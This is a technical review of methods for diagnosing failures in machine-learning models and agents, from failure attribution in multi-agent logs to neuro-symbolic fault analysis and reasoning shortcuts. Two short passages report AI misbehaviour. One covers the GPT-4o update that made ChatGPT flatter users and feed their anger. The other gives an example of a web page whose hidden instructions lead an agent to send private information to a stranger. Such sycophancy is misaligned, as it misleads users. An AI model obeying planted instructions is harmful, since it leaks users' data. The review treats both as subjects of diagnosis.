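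Rerunning the agent with a step corrected directly tests whether the correction would have prevented the failure, but it takes more resources and isn't always possible. If the step sent an email or deleted a file, developers need a safe copy of the environment in which to repeat it. They also need enough reruns, with and without the correction, to distinguish the correction's effect from chance.

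Planting an error in a successful run gives a more reliable label than asking someone to find one afterwards. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed trajectories. Its makers inserted a known error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. On 300 of the text trajectories, Deng and colleagues got these results with three language models:

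| Method | Exact step named |
|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 68.3% to 71.7% |
| AgentRx | 63.7% to 69.0% |
| DeFA | 76.3% to 80.3% |

Here, AgentRx's constraints gave no clear advantage over just reading the log. All scores were much higher than on the original benchmark, perhaps because a planted error stands out in a run that was otherwise going well. Results on planted errors may therefore overstate how well these methods find natural ones.

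Google's Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA) analyses sessions from agents in use to find failures that recur across many of them, according to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026). It verifies the recurring patterns and investigates their causes in a copy of the deployed source code. Developers then changed an agent's prompt and replayed 32 sessions. The agent bypassed seat selection in 2 of them, down from 15, and omitted a dietary preference in none, down from 7.

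The drop from 15 to 2 is large enough that the new prompt probably helped. Replaying the same sessions with the old prompt would show how much of the drop was chance. This check is especially important if the developers picked those sessions because they contained failures.

Finding patterns may also be easier than diagnosing single failures. Zhang and colleagues' judges were poor at diagnosing individual trajectories, but all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One.

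### Do people agree on the decisive step?

All the scores on Who&When depend on labels that its three expert annotators found hard to assign. They spent a total of about 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own. They disagreed about some of the uncertain cases and discussed them until they reached a consensus. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging which mistake was most serious can be subjective.

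Barke and colleagues report much stronger agreement. Three people independently labelled 30 trajectories, and the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of them was 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two people agree on 91% of cases and would agree on 20% by chance, κ is (0.91 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 0.89. Barke and colleagues take the result as a sign that their categories are well defined. Two people can still agree on the category of an error, such as misreading a tool's output, but choose different steps in the log.

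One response is to also accept predictions within a fixed distance of the labelled step, as in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for failure attribution. This changes the ranking on Who&When. When predictions within three steps were accepted, DeFA scored between 69% and 72% with the three language models, and reading the whole log at once scored between 61% and 73%. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from the graph. However, most of these trajectories have ten steps or fewer, so three steps on either side can cover most of the log.

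The definition also affects the label. Barke and colleagues describe a trajectory from Who&When in which the original annotators blamed an early failure by the web-browsing agent. The orchestrator recovered from that failure by switching to the file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. A program that names the early step is therefore scored as correct on Who&When but incorrect on the AgentRx benchmark.

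## Does the cause lie in the data, the features or the model?

A developer who knows which agent step or camera module went wrong still doesn't know what to change. The model at fault may have learned from too few examples or from wrongly labelled ones. It may lack information that it needs, or its structure may be too simple for the patterns in the data. Any of these could make the same component produce the same wrong output, as with the shaded roads in Stockholm. These causes can also occur together, and then the benefit of fixing one depends on whether the others have been fixed.

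### Sharing out the credit

Suppose a delivery company has a model that predicts which parcels will arrive late, and the model is wrong 20% of the time. The developers suspect two causes. The model doesn't receive the weather forecast, and it has trained on only a quarter of the company's records. They try each remedy alone and then both together:

| Remedy | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Add the forecast | 12% |
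| Add the other records | 15% |
| Add both | 11% |

Adding the forecast removes 8 points of error if the developers do it first, but only 4 if they have already added the records. Adding the records removes 5 points if done first and 1 if done second. The remedies overlap, perhaps because a model with more records can learn that mountain routes often run late in January, which partly makes up for not having the forecast.

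A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages each remedy's contribution over every possible order. The forecast gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points and the records get (5 + 1)/2 = 3, which add up to the full improvement of 9. Of those 9 points, 4 can be removed only with the forecast, 1 only with the records, and 4 with either remedy. The Shapley value splits the last 4 equally, but this is a convention, and nothing in the table shows that it is the true division. A developer who can apply only one remedy should instead compare the improvement from each one alone, which is 8 points for the forecast and 5 for the records.

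Bertossi describes a different score, called responsibility. A factor scores 1 if changing it alone would change the outcome. If k other factors have to change as well, and changing those others wouldn't be enough without it, the factor scores 1/(1 + k), using the smallest such k. The outcome has to be a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the model meets a target:

| Target | Responsibility of the missing forecast | Responsibility of the missing records |
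|---|---|---|
| Error of 15% or less | 1 | 1 |
| Error of 12% or less | 1 | 0 |
| Error of 11% or less | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The four measurements haven't changed, yet the missing records are fully responsible, not responsible or half responsible, depending on the target.

One cause can also hide another. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, and all four combinations of open and closed are equally common. A linear classifier that receives the state of only one valve is wrong half the time. Replacing it with a more flexible model doesn't help, because the state of one valve alone carries no information about failure. Giving the linear classifier both valves reduces the error to 25% at best. Making both changes reduces it to zero. A developer who tried only the flexible model would wrongly conclude that the model's structure did not contribute to the errors.

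OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. The update combined changes in how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The withdrawal restored the earlier behaviour but didn't show how much each change had contributed. As with the semantic referee's three extra channels, separating the effects of three changes would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and ten changes would take 1,024.

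### Noise, bias and variance

Another approach is to divide the error mathematically. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use three parts, each with its own remedy:

- noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features, and the remedy is to measure new ones;
- bias is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction differs from the best one, and the remedy is a more flexible model;
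- variance is the error that arises because models trained on different samples depart from the typical prediction, and the remedy is more data.

Take a group of parcels with identical features, 90% of which arrive on time. The best prediction is "on time", so the noise is 10%. Suppose we train 100 models on different samples and 80 of them predict "on time". The typical prediction is the best one, so the bias is zero, and the variance is 20%. The average error is

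0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

This is less than 10% plus 20% because the 20 models that predict "late" are right about the parcels that are late. For yes-or-no predictions, the noise is therefore multiplied by a weight that depends on the models. Here the weight is 0.6, so the total is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.26. The effect of a missing feature therefore depends partly on the training data, even in this calculation. With squared error, the three parts add up without weights.

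Chen and colleagues studied why models make more mistakes about some groups than others. In one experiment, a model used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and missed high earners more often among women than men. That gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, so a good part of it came from too little data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes but only 16% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features may explain managers' salaries better for men, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

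Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining on different samples. Noise and bias are harder to estimate because both depend on the best possible predictor, which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes is typically unavailable in practice. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the noise in the income data. For men, one method gave a range of 10% to 19% and another gave 0.1% to 4%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. The estimates were all higher for men than for women, however.

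A learning curve avoids some of this difficulty. Chen and colleagues assume that error falls with the number of training examples n as

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

where δ is what would remain with unlimited data. In the parcel example, four times as many records cut the error from 20% to 15%. If β is 0.5, δ is 10%. If β is 0.25, δ is about 3%. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly, and they remain close for a long time: with 16 times the original records, they predict errors of 12.5% and 11.5%. The developers would need a lot more data to find out how much data could help.

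Even a well-estimated δ combines noise with any bias that more data can't remove. Two models that use the same features have the same noise, so any difference between their δ values comes from bias. If a more flexible model has a lower δ, the original model's structure was part of the problem. If no other model does better, the features may be inadequate, or all the models may share a limitation. Random mistakes in recording which parcels were late would also count as noise, and adding the weather forecast wouldn't remove them.

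### When a model does worse in a new place

A distribution shift can make a model less accurate even though nobody has changed the model. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide the resulting drop in performance among the parts of the data distribution that shifted. The user supplies a causal graph, with arrows showing which variables directly influence others. For hospital patients, it might have arrows from age to vital signs and from both to death. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given the variables that directly influence it. The method estimates the model's performance for each combination of old and new mechanisms, then uses Shapley values to divide the drop among the mechanisms.

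Most of these combinations don't exist in any real hospital, so the method simulates them by reweighting the old data. Suppose 20% of patients are elderly in the old hospital and 60% in the new one. The model is wrong about 30% of elderly patients and 10% of the others, so its error in the old hospital is 14%. If we give each elderly patient a weight of 3 and each other patient a weight of 0.5, we get the new hospital's mix of ages and an error of 22%. If the model's error in the new hospital is 26%, the change in ages accounts for 8 of the 12 extra percentage points when we apply that change first.

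Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on records from four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to four in the South, using 250 patients from the South for the analysis. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age should matter. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened, to age. When they trained a new model with more older patients, the drop in performance was 36.6% smaller. The two percentages needn't match, because the attribution keeps the model fixed while retraining changes it.

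The causal graph has to come from outside knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues show with a model that predicts Y as a fixed multiple of X. Suppose the multiple is 0.5, and the effect equals the cause plus random noise of the same size in two cases. In the first, Y causes X, and the average of Y moves from 0 to 2. In the second, X causes Y, and the average of X moves from 0 to 2. The model's mean squared error rises by exactly 1 in both cases, but the rise comes from a change in Y's distribution in the first and in X's distribution in the second. In general, observations alone can't establish which way the arrow points. When Zhang and colleagues gave the method a graph with the arrow reversed, it attributed the change to both mechanisms.

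The method also assumes that the user has measured every variable in the graph, that the mechanisms shift independently, and that the old data include every kind of case found in the new place. If the old hospital treated nobody over 80, reweighting its data cannot show how the model performs on 85-year-old patients.

Even if the attribution to age is correct, several remedies are possible. The developers could collect more data on elderly patients, add a feature that matters mostly in old age, or use a model that can treat the two age groups differently. The attribution also explains only the 12 extra points of error, not the 14% error the model already had in the old hospital.

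### Tracing an error to training examples

One way to test whether the training labels caused a mistake is to change a label, retrain the model and see whether the mistake goes away. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) explains why this often fails. In its example, a script has labelled all five cars in a training set as animals, and the classifier then labels a new car as an animal. Correcting one of the five labels doesn't change this prediction because the other four are still wrong.

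They use a score called the probability of sufficiency. For a training example i with the label yᵢ, it is

P(the error occurs once label i is set to yᵢ | no error, and label i is not yᵢ)

Suppose the classifier labels the new car "animal" whenever at least three of the five training cars have that label. To score one of the five, we consider every labelling in which this car is a "vehicle" and the new car is classified correctly. The other four can then include at most two "animals", which allows 11 labellings. Changing this car's label to "animal" causes the error again in the six labellings with exactly two "animals". If all labellings are equally likely, the score is 6/11, or about 0.55, even though correcting this label alone would not fix the error. Chakarov and colleagues give more weight to labellings close to the actual one, because they assume that few labels are wrong.

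Retraining for thousands of labellings would take too long, so their program, Psi, approximates the effect of each change from a single training run. They tested it by corrupting 10% of the labels in four datasets. The table shows the share of flagged examples whose labels really were wrong, and random guessing would score 10%:

| Data | Corrupted labels | Logistic regression | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
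| Film reviews | Reviews containing a certain word | 58% | 100% |
| Incomes | One demographic group | 70% | 100% |
| Two separate clusters | Random | 93% | 38% |
| Concentric clusters | Random | 11% | 18% |

The program didn't find all the bad labels. With decision trees on the film reviews, every label it flagged was wrong, but flipping those labels reduced the error only from 26% to 21%. The error had been 18% before the labels were corrupted.

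The last row shows what happens when the main fault is in the model's structure rather than the labels. Logistic regression separates classes with a straight boundary, so it can't separate concentric clusters, and it got 47% of cases wrong before anyone corrupted a label. Psi can only return training labels, so it still returned some, but they were hardly more likely to be wrong than labels chosen at random.

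For neural networks, data attribution methods usually estimate each example's effect from gradients, which describe how a small change to each of the network's parameters would change its loss. One such method, influence functions, estimates how the loss on a test case would change if a training example counted slightly more:

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Here, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment in which Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the training labels and showed that influence functions can help find the flipped labels. After Koh and Liang's work, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) introduced a method that follows training step by step and adds up how much each training example changed the loss on the test case.

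The formula for influence functions is accurate only for small changes, and it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which may not be true for a large network. It also considers one example at a time, so it can miss a mistake caused by many examples together. If a hundred near-identical photographs share a wrong label, each may get a low score even though the group caused the mistake.

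A high score doesn't mean that a label is wrong. A correctly labelled photograph of a dark canal could push a network towards labelling a dark road as water. Removing the photograph might correct the road's label but make the network mislabel canals. In that case, the network needs height data to tell them apart.

### Planting a fault to test an explanation

Researchers can check a diagnostic method by creating a model with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did this for methods that colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a model. They planted faults in the training data, the model and the test images:

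| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| All birds appear against the sky, and all dogs against bamboo | The colouring covered the background |
| 10% of training labels are wrong | The colouring looked much the same whether an image's label was right or wrong |
| Some layers of the network have random parameters | With several methods, the colouring hardly changed when the upper layers were random |
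| The images are unlike the training data | In some settings, the colouring looked like that of a suitable model |

The background fault was the only one the colourings clearly revealed. The network had learned it thoroughly, reaching 97% accuracy on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. Even here, the result depends partly on which of two versions of the ideal answer Adebayo and colleagues compared the colourings with. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 out of 1 on the more lenient version, but two scored below 0.08 on the stricter one.

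They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The participants saw images, predictions and colourings, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. These are the median ratings with three of the methods:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
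| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the model that relied on the background got the same median rating as the normal one. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's colouring wasn't where they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected the model with wrong training labels more firmly, mostly because its predictions were wrong, which people who know dog breeds can detect without an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on the colourings in less familiar tasks. They also cite other user studies from 2020 that cast doubt on how much the colourings help people find mistakes.

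The results apply only to this kind of explanation. In preliminary tests, Adebayo and colleagues found methods based on concepts, and methods that rank training examples, more promising. The four faults they tested also leave out some of the hardest cases, such as a missing feature or a model too simple for its task, and they acknowledge that their categories may not suit errors with several causes. A harder test would train three copies of the parcel model, one without the forecast, one without most of the records and one without both, and check whether a method could tell them apart.

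*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* also describes a design in which people use explanations to suggest improvements, and the explanations are scored by how much the model improves. This measures usefulness directly, but an explanation can score well by leading to a fix that works for another reason. In the parcel example, someone who wrongly blamed the whole error on a shortage of records would still reduce it by 5 points.

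### Agents that run the checks

Developers often have to combine evidence from many separate tests. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) uses language-model agents to do this. The tool first runs standard checks on the data and the model, with up to 80 available (44 for tables, 19 for text and 17 for images). These test for problems such as conflicting labels, examples that appear in both the training and test sets, and groups of cases on which the model does badly. Three agents then interpret the dataset's statistics, the results of the checks and the details of the saved model. A fourth agent connects their findings, proposes causes and remedies with the help of a web search, and ranks them by severity and confidence.

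The published evidence comes from one consulting project, in which a company wanted to measure food waste from photographs. DeepFix reported two problems. First, the developers had divided the images badly, so that 75% of the labels in the test set never appeared in the training set. The difference between the two sets of labels was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the warning threshold was 0.15. Second, the colours differed, with gaps of 0.42 for brightness, 0.83 for red and 0.96 for blue on another scale from 0 to 1. DeepFix concluded that the company had not taken its photographs in a standard way.

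Seydou and Sharma report that both conclusions were correct, and that finding the second by hand would have meant viewing hundreds of images. The numbers alone don't prove the second, because if the test set contains different foods from the training set, its colours will differ even with the same camera and lighting. Comparing photographs of the same food taken on different occasions would show whether the camera or lighting had changed. Dividing the images again at random wouldn't show this, since it would mix both the foods and the lighting across the two sets.

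Seydou and Sharma don't report how much the model improved after the repairs. They plan to compare DeepFix with fixed rules, measure how highly it ranks the correct cause, and study 30 users. The comparison with fixed rules matters most here, because the checks found the missing labels before any agent saw them.

### Looking inside the model

All the colouring methods use a network's internal numbers only to produce the colouring. Reading those numbers directly can sometimes show whether the network lacks a feature or has the information but doesn't use it. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which looks for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, like the one Abid and colleagues found for "stripes". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains linear probes and several other tools for general readers.

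If a linear probe could separate shaded tarmac from water on new satellite images, the images would contain enough information to tell them apart, so the network wouldn't strictly need height data. If the probe failed, the images might lack that information, or the network might have discarded it or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't find.

More ambitious attempts to label everything inside a network have had problems. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God", but which could also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text or to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the same model also reported different results, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical work such as lie detection. For a diagnosis, such a map can at most suggest hypotheses to test by changing the input or the training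 data.

### Diagnosing from outside

People who study AI incidents from news reports usually can't run any of these tests. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, developed a method for this situation, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Their taxonomy covers a system's goal, the technology behind it and the technical causes of its failure, such as "distributional bias". An annotator works through an incident in this order:

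1. Identify the system's goal from the reports, for example translation.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal.
3. Infer the likely technology from the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge.
4. Infer the likely causes of the failure in the same way.

The annotator marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only more likely than usual. The annotator also links each label to a passage in the reports and justifies it in writing. This is a form of abduction that relies on experts to know which faults lead to which symptoms.

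Pittaras and McGregor first applied the taxonomy to 41 incidents. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 causes, and marked 48.7% of the labels as known. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for causes, but it was probably lower, because the goal of a system is nearly always known. If every goal was known, about 39% of the technology and cause labels were.

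The distinction between known and potential causes helps prevent readers from mistaking a guess for a finding. But annotators consult the labels of earlier incidents, so they can repeat a mistaken label in later ones. If ten face recognition failures are all labeled "distributional bias", the later labels may partly repeat the earlier ones, so the ten shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The database has grown much faster than the analysis of its records. It held 1,505 records in June 2026, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to the whole collection.

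*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public reports of incidents involving AI agents leave out much of the evidence an investigator needs. It recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and share them with investigators. In one example, a web page contains hidden instructions that cause an agent to send private information to a stranger. The developer could blame the page or the lack of a filter for such instructions. Both are part of the cause, and a different party would fix each one.

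Records from inside an organisation are better evidence, though using them also involves choices. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, and included only those with a documented root cause. Two researchers classified them with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which is strong agreement about what the documents contain. But if an engineer had blamed the wrong component, both researchers would probably have repeated the mistake. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) assigned every incident to a single category of cause. When several factors had contributed, the researchers chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary, so reordering the summary could have changed the assigned cause.

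## Does the added knowledge help, and what does it cost?

An incident record that blames the wrong component can still lead to a repair that works, and then nobody has a reason to look for the real cause. Whether a diagnosis was useful therefore depends on what we measure:

- correctness, meaning that the diagnosis names the true fault;
- repair, meaning that acting on the diagnosis stops the failure;
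- help to people, meaning that developers find and fix more faults with the diagnosis than without it, or fix them faster.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a correct diagnosis helps little if the developers would have found the fault just as quickly without it.

Most experiments that add knowledge to a learned model report how accurate the model became, not whether its errors were diagnosed correctly. Accuracy is easier to measure, but it can rise without a correct diagnosis. The semantic referee made satellite maps more accurate, yet little of its improvement on roads came from the kinds of shadow error it was meant to explain.

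### Do people debug better with it?

A controlled experiment could test whether knowledge-based diagnoses help developers repair models. Researchers would give developers models with planted faults, give a randomly chosen group a knowledge-based diagnosis as well, and measure how many faults each group repaired and how long the repairs took. Another group should receive a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because an explanation that people trust too easily could do more harm than good.

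Several studies involved people, but none shows whether explicit knowledge helps anyone fix a model. Gilpin's 100 raters judged how convincing an explanation was. Dimitriou and colleagues' volunteers predicted which label a classifier would choose. Adebayo and colleagues' 54 testers judged faulty models, but they saw coloured images instead of explicit knowledge, and they only had to reject a bad model, not repair it.

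The same gap exists for machines. Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Multimodal Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection*, describe a system that supports human experts, but they evaluated it without any, assuming that people supply every input instantly and accept every suggestion. They say a study of how people use the system would be a substantial contribution, but leave it out of scope. The benefit of these systems to people is therefore still an assumption.

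Such a study would also need enough participants. Suppose 50% of developers find a fault unaided and 70% find it with a diagnosis. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 people in each group if each person worked on only one fault. The 30 users Seydou and Sharma plan to study would be too few unless each worked on several faults.

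### Finding broken parts in a model factory

Industrial machines are a useful comparison because researchers can break a part on purpose and then check whether a diagnostic system finds the fault. Two groups linked to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, have tested neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit knowledge, on this task.

Klein, Malburg and Bergmann (2025), in *Combining informed data-driven anomaly detection with knowledge graphs for root cause analysis*, used recordings from a small model factory with five workstations and 61 streams of sensor and control data. The recordings contain 28 kinds of labelled fault, such as air leaks, false signals from light barriers and vibrating conveyor motors. Their system works in four steps:

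1. A neural network trained only on normal operation flags a four-second recording as abnormal.
2. The program compares the recording with a similar normal one and ranks the data streams by how much they contributed to the alarm.
3. A query looks up which components each suspicious stream belongs to, and which faults those components can have.
4. Constraints remove faults that don't fit. The component must have been running at the time, and the expected symptom must be present.

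Learning alone stops after step 2 with a list of suspicious data streams, which the knowledge graph turns into parts and faults. In the best configuration, the system found the right answer for 60% of the anomalies it had detected. It offered 4.1 fault labels, or 2.3 components, for every correct one. By comparison, testing the 15 components in random order would take about 7.5 attempts.

Those figures leave out the other 40%. If a technician followed the system's suggestions and searched at random whenever those failed, the average would be roughly 4.4 components per detected fault, still clearly fewer than 7.5. None of these figures include faults that the network never detected.

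Adding the constraints in step 4 roughly halved the number of candidates, while the share of faults found stayed about the same. This is the clearest evidence that knowledge helped, because nothing else in the system changed. Another experiment replaced the streams the network had flagged as suspicious with the correct ones. The queries then found every fault, after 1.4 components on average, so the failures came mainly from the network flagging the wrong sensors. This result probably somewhat overstates how well the graph works, because an expert had decided which streams reveal which fault after studying both the graph and the recordings.

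Knowledge made less difference to detection. Klein and colleagues let the network learn which data streams are related, then used the graph to remove relationships that the experts hadn't listed. Without this filter, the network detected anomalies about equally well, although many of the relationships it learned had no obvious causal basis. Detection accuracy alone wouldn't have been enough to distinguish the filtered version from the unfiltered one.

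All these results come from one factory model and one knowledge graph. Klein and colleagues say that few public datasets contain both recorded faults and the expert knowledge to go with them.

### Following a fault from part to part

Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller's system starts from an error code, like the ones a car's computer stores. The knowledge graph suggests a component to check, and a neural network classifies the signal from that component's sensor. If the signal is abnormal, the system checks every component that could have affected this one, and continues until it finds no further anomalies. The result is a fault path, a chain from the probable root cause to the symptoms.

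The test used 4,000 artificial cases, each with 129 components. A program simulated the classifiers by giving each one an accuracy and then choosing right or wrong answers at random to match it. With perfect classifiers, the system solved every case. This confirms the system's code works, but the result was almost guaranteed because each case came with a graph that contained its true causal links.

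Results with imperfect classifiers are more informative. When the classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, one component was faulty and there were few links, the system found 94% of the true fault paths. It found only 19% when the classifiers were 90% to 95% accurate, 12 components were faulty and each component had up to 25 links.

The reason is that errors accumulate along the way. If each check is right with probability 0.97 and the errors are independent, the chance of making no mistake is

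10 checks: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

25 checks: 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47

This agrees with Bohne and colleagues' advice to keep the number of checks below 25 if at least half of the diagnoses should be entirely right.

More links in the graph give the search another route to a fault that it would otherwise miss, but they also let one false alarm spoil many fault paths. In a series of cases where 20% of components were faulty, Bohne and colleagues raised the maximum share of components that could affect any one component from 1% to 10%. The number of faults reached by another route roughly quadrupled, but the share of true fault paths found fell from 95% to 72%.

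Bohne and colleagues argue that without the graph, a system relying on learning alone would have to check every component and still wouldn't know which anomaly caused which. They don't measure this, but a rough calculation supports the first part. With one faulty component and 97% accuracy, checking all 129 would produce about 3.8 false alarms on average, compared with about 0.3 for a search that needs only ten checks.

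### Why a learned model is harder

These systems use neural networks to diagnose a machine, but they don't diagnose faults in the networks themselves. If a classifier misclassifies the signal from a healthy motor, the system concludes that the motor is faulty, because its list of possible causes contains only machine parts. Bohne and colleagues mention that someone may then replace a working part. They suggest repeating a doubtful check, since a new recording may give a different result. That would help with random errors, but not if the network misclassifies the signal from every motor of that type.

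A factory also has separate parts, each with its own sensors, and engineers know how the parts affect each other. A neural network has no agreed list of parts, and no sensor detects that its training data has too few shaded roads. Someone could draw a graph of possible faults in a model's development, with a test for each, but the faults' effects can overlap, like those of the missing forecast and the missing records in the parcel example.

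The simulated classifiers also made independent errors. Copies of one real network often don't, so a second check may add little.

Faults in data may be a closer match. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (Atzmueller, Bohne and Windler, 2024) describes an analysis of industrial stock records that used two graphs, one recording which parts go into which product and the other recording the movements of parts. The two should balance. If every gearbox contains 8 screws and the factory makes 100 gearboxes, 800 screws should leave the store, so something is wrong if the records show 760.

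The program searched for groups of records in which such differences were common, and specialists investigated them. They found a technical problem in a data import, missing prices for a large group of parts, and different identifiers for the same cost centre. Nobody had planted these faults, and people could correct them directly. However, Atzmueller and colleagues don't report how many suspicious groups turned out to be harmless. They also note that a difference can mean that the experts' model is wrong. For example, the gearbox may now need fewer screws than the outdated parts list shows.

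### How correct reasoning leads to a wrong diagnosis

A diagnosis can be wrong even if the program draws every conclusion correctly, for example because its facts may come from the faulty model. In the model factory, the network that raised the alarm also selected the suspicious streams. In one test case it correctly ranked a faulty light barrier first, but it also listed three streams unrelated to the fault. A query about any of those three would have returned the wrong components, even though the reasoning was valid.

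Rules can also hold in one place and not in another, as with the rule about buildings and water that would fail in Venice.

Missing entries are harder to notice. Many knowledge graphs follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is unknown, not false, but a diagnostic program often can't make that distinction. If the graph has no link from a pump to a valve, Bohne and colleagues' search never goes from the valve to the pump, just as if the pump were known not to affect the valve.

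Klein and colleagues tested this by deleting relevant links. Their exact queries then failed to find some faults even when given the correct data streams. Two other methods, which compare numerical summaries of the graph's entries and can guess at missing links, did better. In some settings they needed only half as many suggestions as exact queries backed by random search. With the complete graph, exact queries did best. Such guessing methods may therefore suit an incomplete graph, but their suggestions no longer follow from what the experts wrote.

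### Right answers from wrong concepts

A more basic problem arises when a network has to learn what the symbols in a rule refer to. The system can fit its training answers as well as possible and obey its rules, but still learn the wrong meaning for some of its concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies these failures, called reasoning shortcuts.

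Here is a small case, adapted from an example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025). A network sees pairs of handwritten digits. It knows that the answer is their sum, but nobody tells it what the individual digits are. There are two training examples:

picture of 4, picture of 5 → 9

picture of 3, picture of 2 → 5

The network could read all four digits correctly, or it could read every 4 as 3, every 5 as 6, every 3 as 1 and every 2 as 4. Both answers would still be right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

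In general, let g be the true digits in a training example, K(g) the answer that the rule gives, and α a way of reading the digits. The reading α fits the training data if

K(α(g)) = K(g) for every training example g.

Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, if order matters, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit. Only one is correct. The number falls if we add more information:

| Added information | Readings that fit |
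|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| The sum of 4 and 3 | 6 |
| The products of both original pairs | 4 |
| The sums of 4 and 3 and of 4 and 2 | 1 |
| The correct labels for 4 and 2 | 1 |

The products leave four readings because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the constraints.

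Suppose the network with the wrong reading is given a 4 and a 2. It reads them as 3 and 4 and answers 7 instead of 6. If we know the answer should be 6, consistency-based diagnosis gives two minimal explanations. Either the network misread the left digit, which must be a 2, or it misread the right digit, which must be a 3. Both explanations are wrong because the network misread both digits, and we could not have foreseen this from its training record, which was perfect.

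Marconato and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to add handwritten digits, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Each pair was either all even or all odd, which allowed a network to exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. The table shows F1 for the sums, followed by F1 for the individual digits:

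| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1%, 0.1% | 99.3%, 0.2% | 98.1%, 0.3% |
| Some digit labels added | 84.9%, 0.1% | 99.3%, 21.5% | 98.1%, 0.2% |
| Digit labels and a penalty for using some digits too rarely | 91.9%, 88.0% | 99.4%, 41.5% | 98.2%, 98.6% |

Two of the systems were almost perfect at addition but almost never recognised a digit when they were trained with only the sums as labels. Labelling some digits didn't fix this by itself, and the combination that worked for two systems worked much less well for the third.

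More data may not help either. When the training set contained every possible pair of digits, between 83% and 100% of the successful training runs still learned a shortcut. For instance, a network that sees both digits together can report "0 and 9" for any pair that adds up to 9. Shortcuts disappeared from this experiment when Marconato and colleagues forced the network to read each digit separately.

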